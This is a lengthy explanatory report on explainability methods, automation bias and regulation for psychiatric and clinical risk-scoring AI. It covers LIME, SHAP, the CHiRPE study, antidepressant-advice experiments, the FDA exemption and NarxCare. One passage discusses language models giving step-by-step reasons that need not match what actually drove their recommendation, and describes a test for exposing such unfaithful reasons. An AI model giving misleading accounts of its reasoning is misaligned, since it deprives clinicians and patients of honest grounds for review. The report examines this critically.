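LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) replaces a complicated model with a simple one that holds only for patients similar to the one being assessed. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes the procedure. To explain why a model flagged a clinical note, the software makes many copies of the note, deletes random words from each, and runs every copy through the model. It then fits a linear model with a fixed number of terms, perhaps ten, to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The clinician sees ten words, each with a weight for or against the flag.

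LIME is good at exposing models that make correct predictions for the wrong reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism and classified 94% of test posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appears in message headers. That word occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. A similar check on a suicide-risk model might show that it responds to a template's wording rather than to anything the patient said.

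Perhaps the most common use of explanations is to help developers troubleshoot a model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites a survey in which organisations often used explanations only for this purpose and did not show them to users.

LIME fails when the model's behaviour changes sharply close to the patient, because a simple linear model cannot fit those changes. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how well the simple model fits and showing users the result. Someone also has to define what counts as close, and a different definition can produce a different list of words. Lundberg and Lee add that LIME's usual settings do not yield Shapley values, so its weights may not add up to the score. They derive settings that do yield Shapley values, and one common version of SHAP uses them.

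### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would reverse the result. Rudin's example is a loan applicant who would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. The method takes a model, a record and a threshold and returns an altered record.

Suppose the invented service flags anyone whose risk is 4% or more. The 30-year-old, at 6.5%, would not have been flagged if they had no prior attempt (2.1%), had not arrived with the police (3.3%) or were 56 years old (just under 4%). All three explanations are true, and which change is smallest depends on how many years of age the developer treats as equivalent to arriving with the police. Rudin also points out that the smallest change differs from person to person and is calculated without facts outside the database.

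A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to a patient's data that would remove the flag. It is of little use as advice to psychiatric patients, who cannot change their age or undo a suicide attempt, whereas a loan applicant can pay off debt. It is more useful when an entry in the record is wrong, because it shows whether correcting the entry would remove the flag. Counterfactuals are harder to compute when a service flags a fixed share of patients, as REACH VET does, because a patient's status then also depends on everyone else's scores.

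A counterfactual shows how the score would change if one feature changed, which SHAP contributions can obscure when features interact. Suppose a model adds 3 to the log-odds for patients who have both a recent discharge and a new opioid prescription, and nothing for either alone. With a patient who has neither as the baseline, SHAP assigns 1.5 to each feature. A clinician might conclude that stopping the prescription would remove half of the increase in the score, but it would remove all of it.

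### Reasons written by a language model

SHAP values, LIME weights and counterfactuals all need interpretation, and a psychiatrist with 15 minutes per patient has little time for it. In *From Explainability to Action*, Kandala, Moharir and Nayak (2025) propose using a language model to interpret them. The model would write a short summary based on the SHAP or LIME output, relevant clinical guidelines and the patient's history. They cite a similar system for suicide risk, in which one model scored clinical notes and a language model turned the main risk and protective factors into a narrative that followed a standard assessment framework. They report no test results for their own design.

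When a language model only translates SHAP output into a summary, someone can check the summary against that output. Checking is harder when the model also makes the judgement, for instance by reading a referral letter, recommending an urgent appointment and giving its reasons. Developers can ask it to write out its reasoning step by step before it answers, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. The steps are text that the model generated, and nothing guarantees that they record what determined the answer, so Kandala and colleagues go too far in describing the technique as transparent by design. Their paper also lists faithfulness, meaning whether the stated reasons match the real ones, among the serious risks of language models, along with invented facts.

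A hospital could test faithfulness without seeing inside the model. Staff would change only the patient's ethnicity in a set of referral letters and run each version several times, because language models' answers can vary at random. If the recommended urgency shifts with ethnicity while the stated reasons mention only sleep and mood, those reasons omit a factor that affected the recommendation. The test can expose unfaithful reasons, but only for the changes staff think to try.

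### Explanations in psychosis clinicians' terms

Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHiRPE*, asked clinicians to help design the explanations. Their system reads transcripts of an interview that clinicians use to identify people at high risk of psychosis. The interview covers 15 symptom domains, such as suspiciousness and ideas of guilt.

Software first divides the interview transcript by symptom domain. A language model, Mistral-7B, rewrites each part as a third-person summary, and a smaller language model trained as a classifier labels each part as high-risk or healthy. The majority label becomes the result for the whole interview. SHAP then calculates how much each word in the summaries contributed to the classification, and the system combines these contributions by sentence and by domain. Another language model, Qwen3-4B, writes a short narrative about an influential domain and adds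 a quotation from the patient.

The researchers used 943 transcripts from 581 people aged 12 to 30 at 24 sites, and held back a fifth for testing. The best versions reached an AUC of 0.97 and an accuracy of about 91%. The accuracy is less impressive because 84% of the transcripts came from high-risk participants, so a model that labelled everyone high-risk would have been 84% accurate. More encouragingly, dividing and summarising the transcripts raised one version's specificity from 40% to 81%, while its sensitivity fell only from 96% to 93%.

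The task was also easier than the one clinics face. The comparison group were healthy volunteers rather than patients with other problems. The labels were research assistants' assessments, so the model learned to reproduce those rather than to predict who would later develop psychosis.

Twenty-eight psychiatrists, psychologists and research assistants then rated seven ways of presenting the explanation, from 1 (not interpretable) to 5 (very interpretable):

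| Format | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of influential words | 2.18 |
| Transcript or summary with influential words highlighted | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptom domains | 3.71 |
| One narrative | 4.08 |
| Several narratives | 4.21 |
| Most influential sentences | 4.25 |
| Symptom chart with one narrative | 4.32 |

Ratings of the top four formats did not differ significantly, but clinicians rated all four clearly higher than the two standard displays of individual words. The questionnaire may have encouraged generous ratings because it described the tool as over 90% accurate and the work as very exciting. It also measured which formats clinicians liked, not whether the explanations improved their decisions.

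The more readable formats are further from the model's calculations. A symptom domain's bar shows an average, so strong contributions in opposite directions can cancel out. An automated check found that 6.76% of statements in Qwen3-4B's narratives contradicted their source. That check compared the narratives only with the text they summarised, so it could not show whether they gave the real reasons for the classification. The SHAP values also apply to the words in Mistral-7B's summary rather than the patient's own words. One of the clinicians asked whether the system had received the full transcript or only a summary, which affects how to interpret every explanation it produces.

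### The dispute over interpretable models

Rudin opposes using post hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that matched a complicated model perfectly would make the model unnecessary, while one that matches it 90% of the time is wrong for one patient in ten, and the clinician cannot tell which one. This objection applies more directly to LIME than to SHAP, because exact SHAP contributions always add up to the score. But SHAP can still mislead by leaving out relevant information, as the opioid example shows.

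Rudin suggests two rules. The stricter one would ban an opaque model from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* describes a version that requires the deployer to prove that no such interpretable model exists, and predicts that opaque models would then rarely, if ever, qualify. The milder rule would require a company selling an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. This would cost little and give hospitals a comparison they can seldom make now.

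Others, including the philosopher Alex London, think a tool's demonstrated accuracy matters more than an account of how it works. London observes that doctors often prescribe treatments without knowing how they work. *“Just” accuracy?* summarises his view, then defends explainability on grounds of fairness. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause.

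Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues also prioritise validation over explanation. According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi's group argues that explanations can help people understand a model's general behaviour but not its result for one patient, because users have only intuition to judge whether an explanation of that result makes sense.

Cinà and colleagues reply that this applies mainly to images. When software highlights part of a scan, nobody knows which feature of that part affected the model's output, but an entry in a health record has a plain meaning that a clinician can assess. They also see no need to choose between validating a model and explaining it, because explanations can help developers discard an implausible model before paying for a trial.

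The comparison with medicines is weak in psychiatry for another reason. A drug trial measures what happens to patients, whereas most validation of these tools only compares scores with records that may be biased. An explanation might expose such a bias if it shows a clinician that the score depends on something like admission by police, but a clinician cannot learn from an explanation how many of a tool's flags are false. A hospital therefore needs both explanations and validation.

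The amount of explanation a risk score needs may depend on the decision it informs. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a 2024 review of the arguments, found that some writers would require more explanation as the consequences grow more serious. By that reasoning, a score that might lead to detention needs a fuller explanation than one that prompts a phone call. Some writers in the review would accept less explanation where specialists are scarce and the alternative is no care.

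TIFU (Transparency and Interpretability For Understandability), a 2023 framework for psychiatry, proposes *understandability* in place of explainability. Its designers found that studies of "explainable" AI in mental health seldom defined the word and usually just named a technique. Understandability has two parts, transparency and interpretability. A model is transparent if its inputs, and any features it derives from them, make clinical sense, which is a narrower definition than usual. A model is interpretable if it meets at least one of three conditions: someone can describe how it calculates its output, its parameters have a clinical meaning, or users can explore how the output changes with the inputs.

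Logistic regression meets all three conditions. The third is lenient, because a complicated model could meet it by giving clinicians a screen where they can change a symptom and see how the score changes. Rudin would probably not accept that, since users can try only a few combinations.

Under TIFU's recommendations, researchers may use an opaque model to discover which features matter, but they should then build a simple model from those features and test it on new patients. Where the raw data are brain scans, an opaque component can score each region, and a readable model can combine the scores. Clinicians could then inspect how the scores are combined, though they would have to take the regional scores on trust.

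### Explaining a score to a distressed patient

Most of these methods are meant for developers or clinicians. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests. People also may not understand the explanations they receive. In *The Agony of Opacity*, Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) cite an analysis which found that fewer than 1% of papers on explainability tested their explanations on people.

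Pendse and colleagues, writing about chatbots, cite research showing that distressed people may read neutral information as negative or aimed at them, find new information harder to absorb, and act more readily on what an apparent authority tells them. A patient who learns that a police admission raised their risk score may therefore feel accused, or believe that the score settles their future.

Pendse and colleagues propose *reflective interpretability*, which means that people should be able to understand how an output came about, should know the limits of the help on offer, and should be encouraged to work out what the output means for them. They avoid the word "explainability" because, in their view, an explanation treats the patient as a passive recipient of an expert's knowledge.

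Four techniques from existing mental health care could help clinicians explain a risk score. Psychotherapists describe their role and its limits at the start, and a clinician could likewise explain what the score is for and who makes the decision before discussing the result. In an advance directive, people record while well how they want to be treated in a crisis, and they could include whether they want to hear about risk scores. Psychiatrists adjust a drug's dose according to the patient's response, and could adjust how much detail they give about a score in the same way. The fourth technique is a clear route for complaints.

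More detail can make an explanation more upsetting. Pendse and colleagues warn that a language model's raw reasoning could make people feel pathologised or manipulated, for example if it mentions a plan to change their beliefs. Decision-support tools carry a similar risk wherever patients can read their own notes, because those patients may see reasoning generated for a clinician.

The proposal has not been tested. Pendse and colleagues call for interviews with service users and for studies measuring whether the extra steps increase people's sense of control or discourage them from seeking help. In the meantime, a clinician can explain a well-calibrated score of 6.5% more plainly, for instance by saying that about 65 in 1,000 patients with the same score would attempt suicide and 935 would not.

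## Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

Rules on decision-support algorithms usually leave the decision to a clinician, who is expected to notice and reject bad recommendations. Developers add explanations partly to make bad recommendations easier to spot. Researchers have tested whether explanations help by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice. Clinicians usually did worse with this advice than with none, and explanations seldom helped.

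### Professional review in Illinois law

In 2025, the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* barred people licensed to provide therapy, such as family therapists and advanced practice psychiatric nurses, from letting AI generate recommendations or treatment plans "without review and approval by the licensed professional". They also may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate with clients as a therapist would, or detect emotions or mental states.

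Only the last of these bans depends on review. A therapist may use an AI-drafted treatment plan after checking and approving it, as the law firm HeplerBroom explains. But software that infers depression from a client's voice would presumably be illegal however carefully the therapist checked its output. It is less clear whether a suicide-risk score calculated from a health record counts as detecting a mental state.

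The Illinois General Assembly also lets therapists use AI for "supplementary support", which includes keeping therapy notes and, subject to professional review, analysing anonymised data to track clients' progress. The therapist must first tell the client in writing what the AI is for and obtain consent, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025).

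US federal policy also relies on clinicians' review. The FDA exempts some software from regulation partly because clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the agency has also asked developers to make their models' logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can do this. However, a clinician's signature on a recommendation doesn't show that they would have noticed a mistake in it.

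### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 paper, distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, a clinician fails to act because the software did not prompt them to, for instance by skipping a suicide assessment when no flag appears.

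Clinicians can be much less accurate when an algorithm's advice is wrong than when it is right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. These figures don't show how accurate the radiologists were without advice, so the gap would overstate the harm from wrong suggestions if correct ones improved accuracy.

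### Antidepressant choice

The main psychiatric experiment on wrong advice is *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), which tested 220 American clinicians who prescribe antidepressants, 195 of them psychiatrists. Each clinician chose a drug in 17 scenarios based on five invented patients. Five scenarios had no advice, and 12 had a recommendation that appeared to come from a machine-learning model. The researchers had chosen the recommendations themselves and made a third of them wrong. Each choice scored 1 if a panel of five experts considered it among the best options, 0.5 if fair and 0 if poor.

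Clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice. They averaged 0.384 with correct advice, a difference that could be due to chance, but wrong advice lowered the average to 0.299, a statistically significant drop. Overall, they did no better with the tool than without it, although they would have scored 0.667 if they had followed every recommendation.

The researchers also varied the explanation:

| Explanation shown | Score with correct advice | Score with wrong advice |
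|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| A statement that the advice used diagnostic codes | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four influential features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Experts' rules of thumb for prescribing | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored lowest when wrong advice came with a list of features, which resembles what SHAP produces. This was the only format in which their scores fell significantly below the average without advice. The difference between wrong advice with the list and wrong advice with no explanation could be chance, so the experiment does not prove that the list made wrong advice more persuasive. But it also gave no sign that the list protected anyone. Clinicians were about as confident after wrong advice as after correct advice.

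The clinicians lost more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. Even when the screen recommended one of the best drugs, they averaged only 0.384 out of a possible 1. Those who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar with it at all. Clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning were also more confident and slightly less accurate. Training clinicians to distrust algorithms would therefore not be enough, because they also need to recognise when the algorithm is right.

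A Canadian experiment published in 2023 suggests that psychiatrists can recognise bad advice when asked to judge it. Eighty-three psychiatrists, most of them still in training, read notes on four visits by an invented patient with depression. Each note came with a summary and a treatment recommendation, some of which were wrong. The researchers told some participants that AI had written the summaries and recommendations, and told the others that a psychiatrist had.

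On a five-point scale, participants rated correct recommendations 3.37 on average and wrong ones 1.80. The errors were fairly obvious to anyone who had read the notes. For example, one recommendation was to reduce the dose of a drug that was working. Participants were more lenient with bad summaries, rating them 2.95 against 3.60 for good ones, even though one bad summary left out the drug's side effects. That is worrying because a busy clinician may read only the summary.

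Participants rated correct recommendations lower when they believed the advice came from AI (3.13 versus 3.61), but this belief made no clear difference to their ratings of wrong recommendations. Suspicion of AI therefore seems to have mainly lowered ratings of correct advice, although the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. The experiment measured opinions of the advice, not treatment decisions, so it does not contradict the finding that wrong advice leads to worse prescribing.

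### Explanations that reveal a bias

An explanation should be most useful when a model relies on something irrelevant. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in general medicine with 457 clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' breathing failure. Half also saw a heatmap showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model.

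Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted signs of low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. A clinician who understood the heatmap could have discounted the prediction.

Clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them. With the biased models, accuracy was 2.3 points higher when heatmaps were shown (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the heatmaps may have helped a little or not at all.

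Psychiatric tools mostly work with text and coded records, which Cinà and colleagues consider easier to interpret than highlighted parts of a scan. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide a small test of that view in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*. Their software underlines sentences in a child's medical notes that match official criteria for autism, then suggests a diagnosis based on how many criteria it found. Clinicians can check each piece of evidence against the original text.

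Twenty-one clinicians each assessed four real cases, two with the software and two without. Their accuracy was 57% with it and 67% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. When the software was wrong, clinicians who had finished their medical training were right 67% of the time, while trainees were never right. The reported percentages imply that the trainees' result rests on only four decisions, so it shows little more than that clinicians can miss the software's errors even when its evidence is readable. Both groups were confident both when the software was right and when it was wrong.

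Recent research outside psychiatry has produced similar results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode 40.0% of wrong AI advice without an explanation and 37.7% with one. Explanations made people more willing to follow advice, with no clear difference between good and bad advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy in reading brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding explanations raised accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

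*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) also concludes from earlier clinical studies that explanations change how much weight clinicians give to advice without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. It cites experiments on skin disease in which experienced doctors resisted wrong advice better than laypeople did. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, a 2026 study, nonetheless found that all three types of explanation it tested increased clinicians' trust in a model and their sense of understanding it. If explanations increase trust but not the ability to spot errors, clinicians will follow more of the model's mistakes.

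### How clinicians come to trust a tool

Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen applicants for an online therapy service in Denmark. The psychologists tried a model that reads questionnaire answers and estimates whether an applicant needs treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. The screen showed how likely each option was, how uncertain the model was, and which answers counted for and against each option.

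In one case, the explanation helped the psychologists catch their own oversight. An invented applicant who feared bridges had low total scores on every questionnaire, and several psychologists missed that he had answered yes to a question about phobias until the explanation drew their attention to it. Experiments that give clinicians wrong advice do not measure this benefit.

The psychologists first tried to follow the model's reasoning, then considered the risks, and finally decided when they would rely on it. They would let it send clear cases on to an interview, but not reject anyone or make a diagnosis. They also wanted evidence of its accuracy, and wanted it to take account of what applicants wrote in their own words, which might mention suicidal thoughts.

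Much of their trust came from agreeing with the model. One psychologist trusted it more "because I agree with it, or it agrees with me". Kelly and colleagues warn that early agreement may encourage confirmation bias. Agreement was weak evidence of accuracy here, because the developers had trained the model on treatment choices by psychologists at the same clinic.

Clinicians may not look at an explanation when they agree with the score. One HIV clinician quoted in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026) expected to open the explanation only if the AI's risk rating differed from their own. Clinicians who work this way will miss errors they share with the model. For example, if both overestimate the danger posed by patients who arrive with the police, the clinician would not open the explanation that might reveal why.

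### The Vanderbilt alert trial

The suicide-risk trial at Vanderbilt's neurology clinics involved real patients, but it tested whether a more prominent alert changed clinicians' decisions, not whether an explanation helped. Clinicians decided to assess suicide risk far more often when the alert was a pop-up than when it was a passive message.

Walsh and colleagues found an assessment recorded in the notes for only 63 of the 121 pop-up visits in which clinicians had decided to assess, or 22% of all pop-up visits. The figure for visits with the passive message was 4%. A year earlier, with no alert, the same clinics had recorded assessments in 8% of visits by patients with similar predicted risk. The passive message may therefore have been no better than no alert, although comparing different years gives weaker evidence than randomisation.

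Clinicians dismissed more than half of the pop-ups, but the trial did not show whether they were right to do so, because nobody independently assessed those patients. The trial was too small to detect an effect on suicide attempts, and it had no randomised group without an alert. Clinicians left comments on only 40 of the 596 visits, and four of those comments called the alert inappropriate.

Pop-ups may also lose their effect if clinicians see too many, a problem known as alert fatigue. The 71 clinicians in the trial averaged about eight flagged visits each over six months, so the result may not apply to a service where alerts appear every day.

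### Why review may fail in practice

Participants in these experiments knew that researchers were studying their decisions, and had few other tasks. Clinicians on a busy ward have less time to check an algorithm's advice. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2025 review, reports concerns that time pressure and heavy workloads make clinicians rely too much on software. *SimClinician* (2025), which presents a system for simulating how psychologists work with AI, cites evidence that overloaded doctors reject algorithmic advice more often, to preserve their autonomy. Both could be true, since a clinician who does not examine the reasons for a score can accept or dismiss it equally quickly.

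Fear of blame could discourage clinicians from overriding a flag. If a psychiatrist discharges a flagged patient who then dies by suicide, the record will include the warning the psychiatrist rejected, but if the patient is kept in hospital unnecessarily, nobody can prove that they would have been safe at home. Before the Vanderbilt trial, the researchers consulted the hospital's lawyers to avoid unintended liability for clinicians. Clinicians in the trial still did not decide to assess the patient after most pop-ups, so fear of blame did not dominate their decisions. It may matter more when clinicians must choose between discharging and detaining a patient.

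Clinicians also get little feedback on rare outcomes. Even if the Vanderbilt model's average estimate of just over 3% were accurate, a clinician with eight flagged visits every six months would expect to see about one suicide attempt every two years. A clinician who dismissed every flag would seem right nearly every time and have almost no chance to learn which flags deserved attention.

Training might help clinicians catch errors, but its effects are uncertain. In *Understanding psychiatrist readiness for AI*, a 2026 survey, psychiatrists rated their understanding of current AI at an average of 2.9 out of 5. Those who had received AI training had more trust in AI's future role in mental health care, but that doesn't mean they were better at spotting its mistakes.

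### The case for human review, and ways to improve it

Clinicians have information that the software lacks, such as what the patient said this morning. Chen and colleagues describe a model that predicted suicide attempts among 1,818 patients after an emergency department visit. It combined health records, patients' own answers and clinicians' assessments, and was more accurate than clinicians alone. Walsh and colleagues cite research in which a statistical model and face-to-face screening worked better together than either did alone. These results support including human judgement, but combining it with other information in a formula is different from letting a clinician overrule the score.

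Review also leaves someone responsible for the decision. At GGzE, the Dutch institution developing a suicide-risk algorithm, clinicians will remain fully responsible for assessment during the planned pilot, and the algorithm will only supplement existing policy. Hummel and colleagues report that clinicians there wanted to know which risk factors they could change and which interventions might help. An explanation can help clinicians plan care even if it does not help them notice a wrong score.

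One way to reduce automation bias is to ask clinicians for their judgement before showing them the advice. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026) found this effect in trainee teachers. The evidence from clinicians is less clear. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial with 70 clinicians, diagnostic accuracy was 82% when clinicians gave their opinion first and 85% when the AI did, not a significant difference. Clinicians without AI scored 75%. But the AI alone was right 90% of the time, so the trial had few cases of bad advice with which to test whether judging first protects clinicians.

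If clinicians recorded their own judgment before seeing the software's output, a hospital could also track how often they changed their minds afterward and check whether those changes were improvements. This would take extra time, however, and it cannot remove a bias that the clinician shares with the model.

Software can also withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians treating breathing failure. Treatment accuracy was 62% without AI and 50% when clinicians saw wrong predictions. Replacing those predictions with a message that the model was deferring to the clinician recovered only part of the loss, and clinicians more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions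 to hide, which a hospital could not do with new patients. Withholding scores in suicide-risk tools could lead to similar failures, because staff might likewise take a missing score as reassurance.

Warning people that an AI can make mistakes may also help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a 2026 laboratory study, participants classified tissue samples with the help of a biased AI and then without it. People can carry an AI's bias into their later unaided decisions, and the warning reduced this effect.

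AI could also provide a second opinion when clinicians disagree. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (2026) compared ten language models with 108 early-career clinicians, who rated symptoms in three simulated psychiatric interviews. When two clinicians disagreed, using a language model as a tiebreaker gave more accurate ratings than choosing one clinician's rating at random. The researchers simulated this step from ratings they had already collected, so the study does not show how clinicians would respond to the model's opinion.

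### English guidance on risk scores after self-harm

English guidance instead aims to keep risk scores out of decisions about care after self-harm. In 2022, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, advised clinicians not to use risk assessment tools or scales to predict suicide or further self-harm, or to decide whom to treat or discharge. NICE also advises against sorting patients into low, medium and high risk for these purposes. NHS England's 2025 guidance, *Staying safe from suicide*, also rejects reliance on risk prediction.

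Both favour what psychiatrists call a formulation, in which the clinician and patient work out what lies behind the patient's distress and what would make the patient safer. Kelly and colleagues describe a similar shift in clinical guidelines towards individual formulation. Under this approach, a patient cannot be denied treatment because of a falsely low score, so their care does not depend on a clinician noticing the error.

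NICE's wording presumably covers machine-learning scores as well as paper questionnaires. An alert that only prompts staff to assess more people, like the one at Vanderbilt, is less dangerous than a score used to turn patients away. But the alert still relies on predicting suicide, which NICE advises against in people who have harmed themselves.

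## What developers of proprietary models must disclose

A clinician deciding how seriously to take a suicide-risk flag needs to know how often such flags are wrong. An explanation of one patient's score does not include this error rate. The developer usually knows it, but may keep it and much other information private if the model is proprietary.

### Hidden models, hidden data and hidden use

Companies tend to guard a model's code and weights most closely, but few people need to see them. A hospital can test a model without them by running past patients' records through it and comparing the scores with what happened. When Harris and colleagues measured how few of REACH VET's flags preceded a suicide, they needed to know whom the model had flagged and who had died, not how it calculated the scores. Regulators and independent auditors have more need for the code and weights, since they may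 want to look for programming errors or see how the model treats unusual patients. Auditors can work under a confidentiality agreement, so the company need not reveal the code and weights to competitors.

Many more people need information about the data behind the model. Before a hospital buys a tool, its staff should know where the training records came from, how the developer defined the outcome, and how well the model performed on patients like theirs. Developers should not publish psychiatric notes, but they can publish a summary of them, along with the tool's sensitivity, positive predictive value and calibration in each large group of patients. This would do little to help a rival copy the model. Some companies withhold even basic facts, as Kleine and colleagues found when the makers of three antidepressant tools did not answer their emails.

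Patients first need to know that software has scored them, because otherwise they cannot ask which entries in their record produced the score. A service can conceal the scoring even if the model, including its weights, is public.

### The FDA's exemption for software that clinicians can review

American law gives developers a reason to disclose how their software works. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, which frees its makers from FDA review. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from January of that year, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. Software must meet all four of these conditions:

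1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. Its developer intends the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on the software.

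Software for patients or their carers does not qualify, because the third condition requires a health professional.

The fourth condition works as an explainability rule. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what the tool is for, which patients it suits, what information it uses, how the algorithm reaches a recommendation, and how well it performed in validation. The clinician should also be able to see when relevant information is missing from the patient's record. None of this requires publishing code or weights, so a proprietary model can qualify.

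A developer who would rather not explain the model can seek FDA authorisation instead. The FDA then examines the evidence, but the public usually sees only a summary. With exempt software, the clinician should receive an explanation, but the developer decides whether the product qualifies for the exemption, and the FDA does not check the explanation before hospitals start using the software.

Congress also made the fourth condition depend on what the developer intends. A tool can therefore meet it even if clinicians seldom read the explanation, or read it and still miss the tool's mistakes, as most experiments with wrong advice have found.

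The January 2026 guidance relaxed the FDA's interpretation of the third condition. Under the 2022 version, software could offer a clinician a list of options, but a single specific answer counted as a directive and made the software a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided it meets the other conditions. Because this is an enforcement policy, the agency could reverse it without a new law.

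The FDA still treats urgent decisions as a reason to regulate decision-support software. In 2022, it treated urgency mainly as a sign that the software was directing the clinician. It now emphasizes the fourth condition more, reasoning that a clinician with minutes to act has no time to review the basis for a recommendation.

A flag for the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days, calculated from a health record, would fare roughly like this:

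| Condition | Is it met? |
|---|---|
| No images or diagnostic signals | Yes, if the model uses only entries in the record. Software that analyses recordings of a patient's voice might fail. |
| Medical information | Yes for diagnoses, medications and past visits. Social media posts would be doubtful. |
| Recommendation to a professional | Easier to argue since January 2026 if the flag only prompts staff to ask about suicide. A bare percentage is harder to classify. |
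| Independent review | Only if the developer explains the inputs, method and validation, and the clinician has time to consider them. |

The Vanderbilt alert looks non-urgent by this standard because the clinician could go through a questionnaire with the patient before deciding anything. A ward tool such as PRIME, which predicts incidents over the next 24 hours, is closer to urgent. Staff might have an hour to think about its output, or they might read it as an instruction to act at once.

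The number of predictors also matters. A clinician can check three entries in a record against what they know of the patient. With several hundred predictors, they might check the most influential few but would have to trust the developer about how the rest combine, and it is debatable whether that amounts to independent review.

### NarxCare

Bamboo Health (formerly Appriss Health) has published a lot about NarxCare, its proprietary opioid-risk score, but not enough for doctors to judge a patient's score. American states keep databases of the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense, and many states use NarxCare to summarise each patient's history for doctors and pharmacists. Psychiatrists may see it too, because the databases include ADHD stimulants and sedatives such as benzodiazepines.

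The software gives each patient three scores from 000 to 999, for narcotics, sedatives and stimulants, and a separate score for the risk of a fatal overdose. User guides list the main factors in the first three scores: the number of prescribers, the number of pharmacies, the quantity of drugs and the overlap between prescriptions. They also explain that the last digit of each of these scores is the number of active prescriptions for that type of drug, and that about three-quarters of patients score below 200. The company has not published the exact formula.

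According to the guides, the risk of fatal overdose roughly doubles with every 100 points, so a patient who scores 600 would have about 16 (2⁴) times the risk of a patient who scores 200. But a doctor cannot turn that into a probability without knowing the risk at 200, which matters more to the doctor than the secret weights. If that risk were 1 in 100,000, the risk at 600 would be 16 in 100,000, and nearly every alarm at that score would be false. If it were 1 in 1,000, the risk at 600 would be 1.6%.

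In 2021, outside researchers Gerald Cochran and colleagues reported that the narcotics score could serve as a first screen for risky opioid use, after comparing it with pharmacy patients' answers to a World Health Organization questionnaire on substance use. This does not validate the overdose score, because risky use is a different outcome from fatal overdose. The legal scholar Jennifer Oliva has argued that measures such as the number of prescribers penalise people with complicated illnesses, who have good reasons to see several doctors.

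The inputs can also be wrong, and access to the formula or code would not reveal such errors. In 2021, the journalist Maia Szalavitz described in *Wired* a woman with endometriosis, a painful condition, whose doctors cut off her opioids. Her prescription history included controlled drugs for her dogs, which pharmacies had recorded under her name. To discover the error, she needed to know that the score existed and which prescriptions it had counted.

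The Center for U.S. Policy, an advocacy group, petitioned the FDA in 2023 to treat NarxCare's risk scores as an improperly marketed medical device. It asked the agency to send Bamboo a warning letter, order a recall, and tell health professionals not to use the scores. The group could cite the FDA's 2022 guidance, whose examples of devices include software that identifies possible opioid addiction from prescription patterns and other data.

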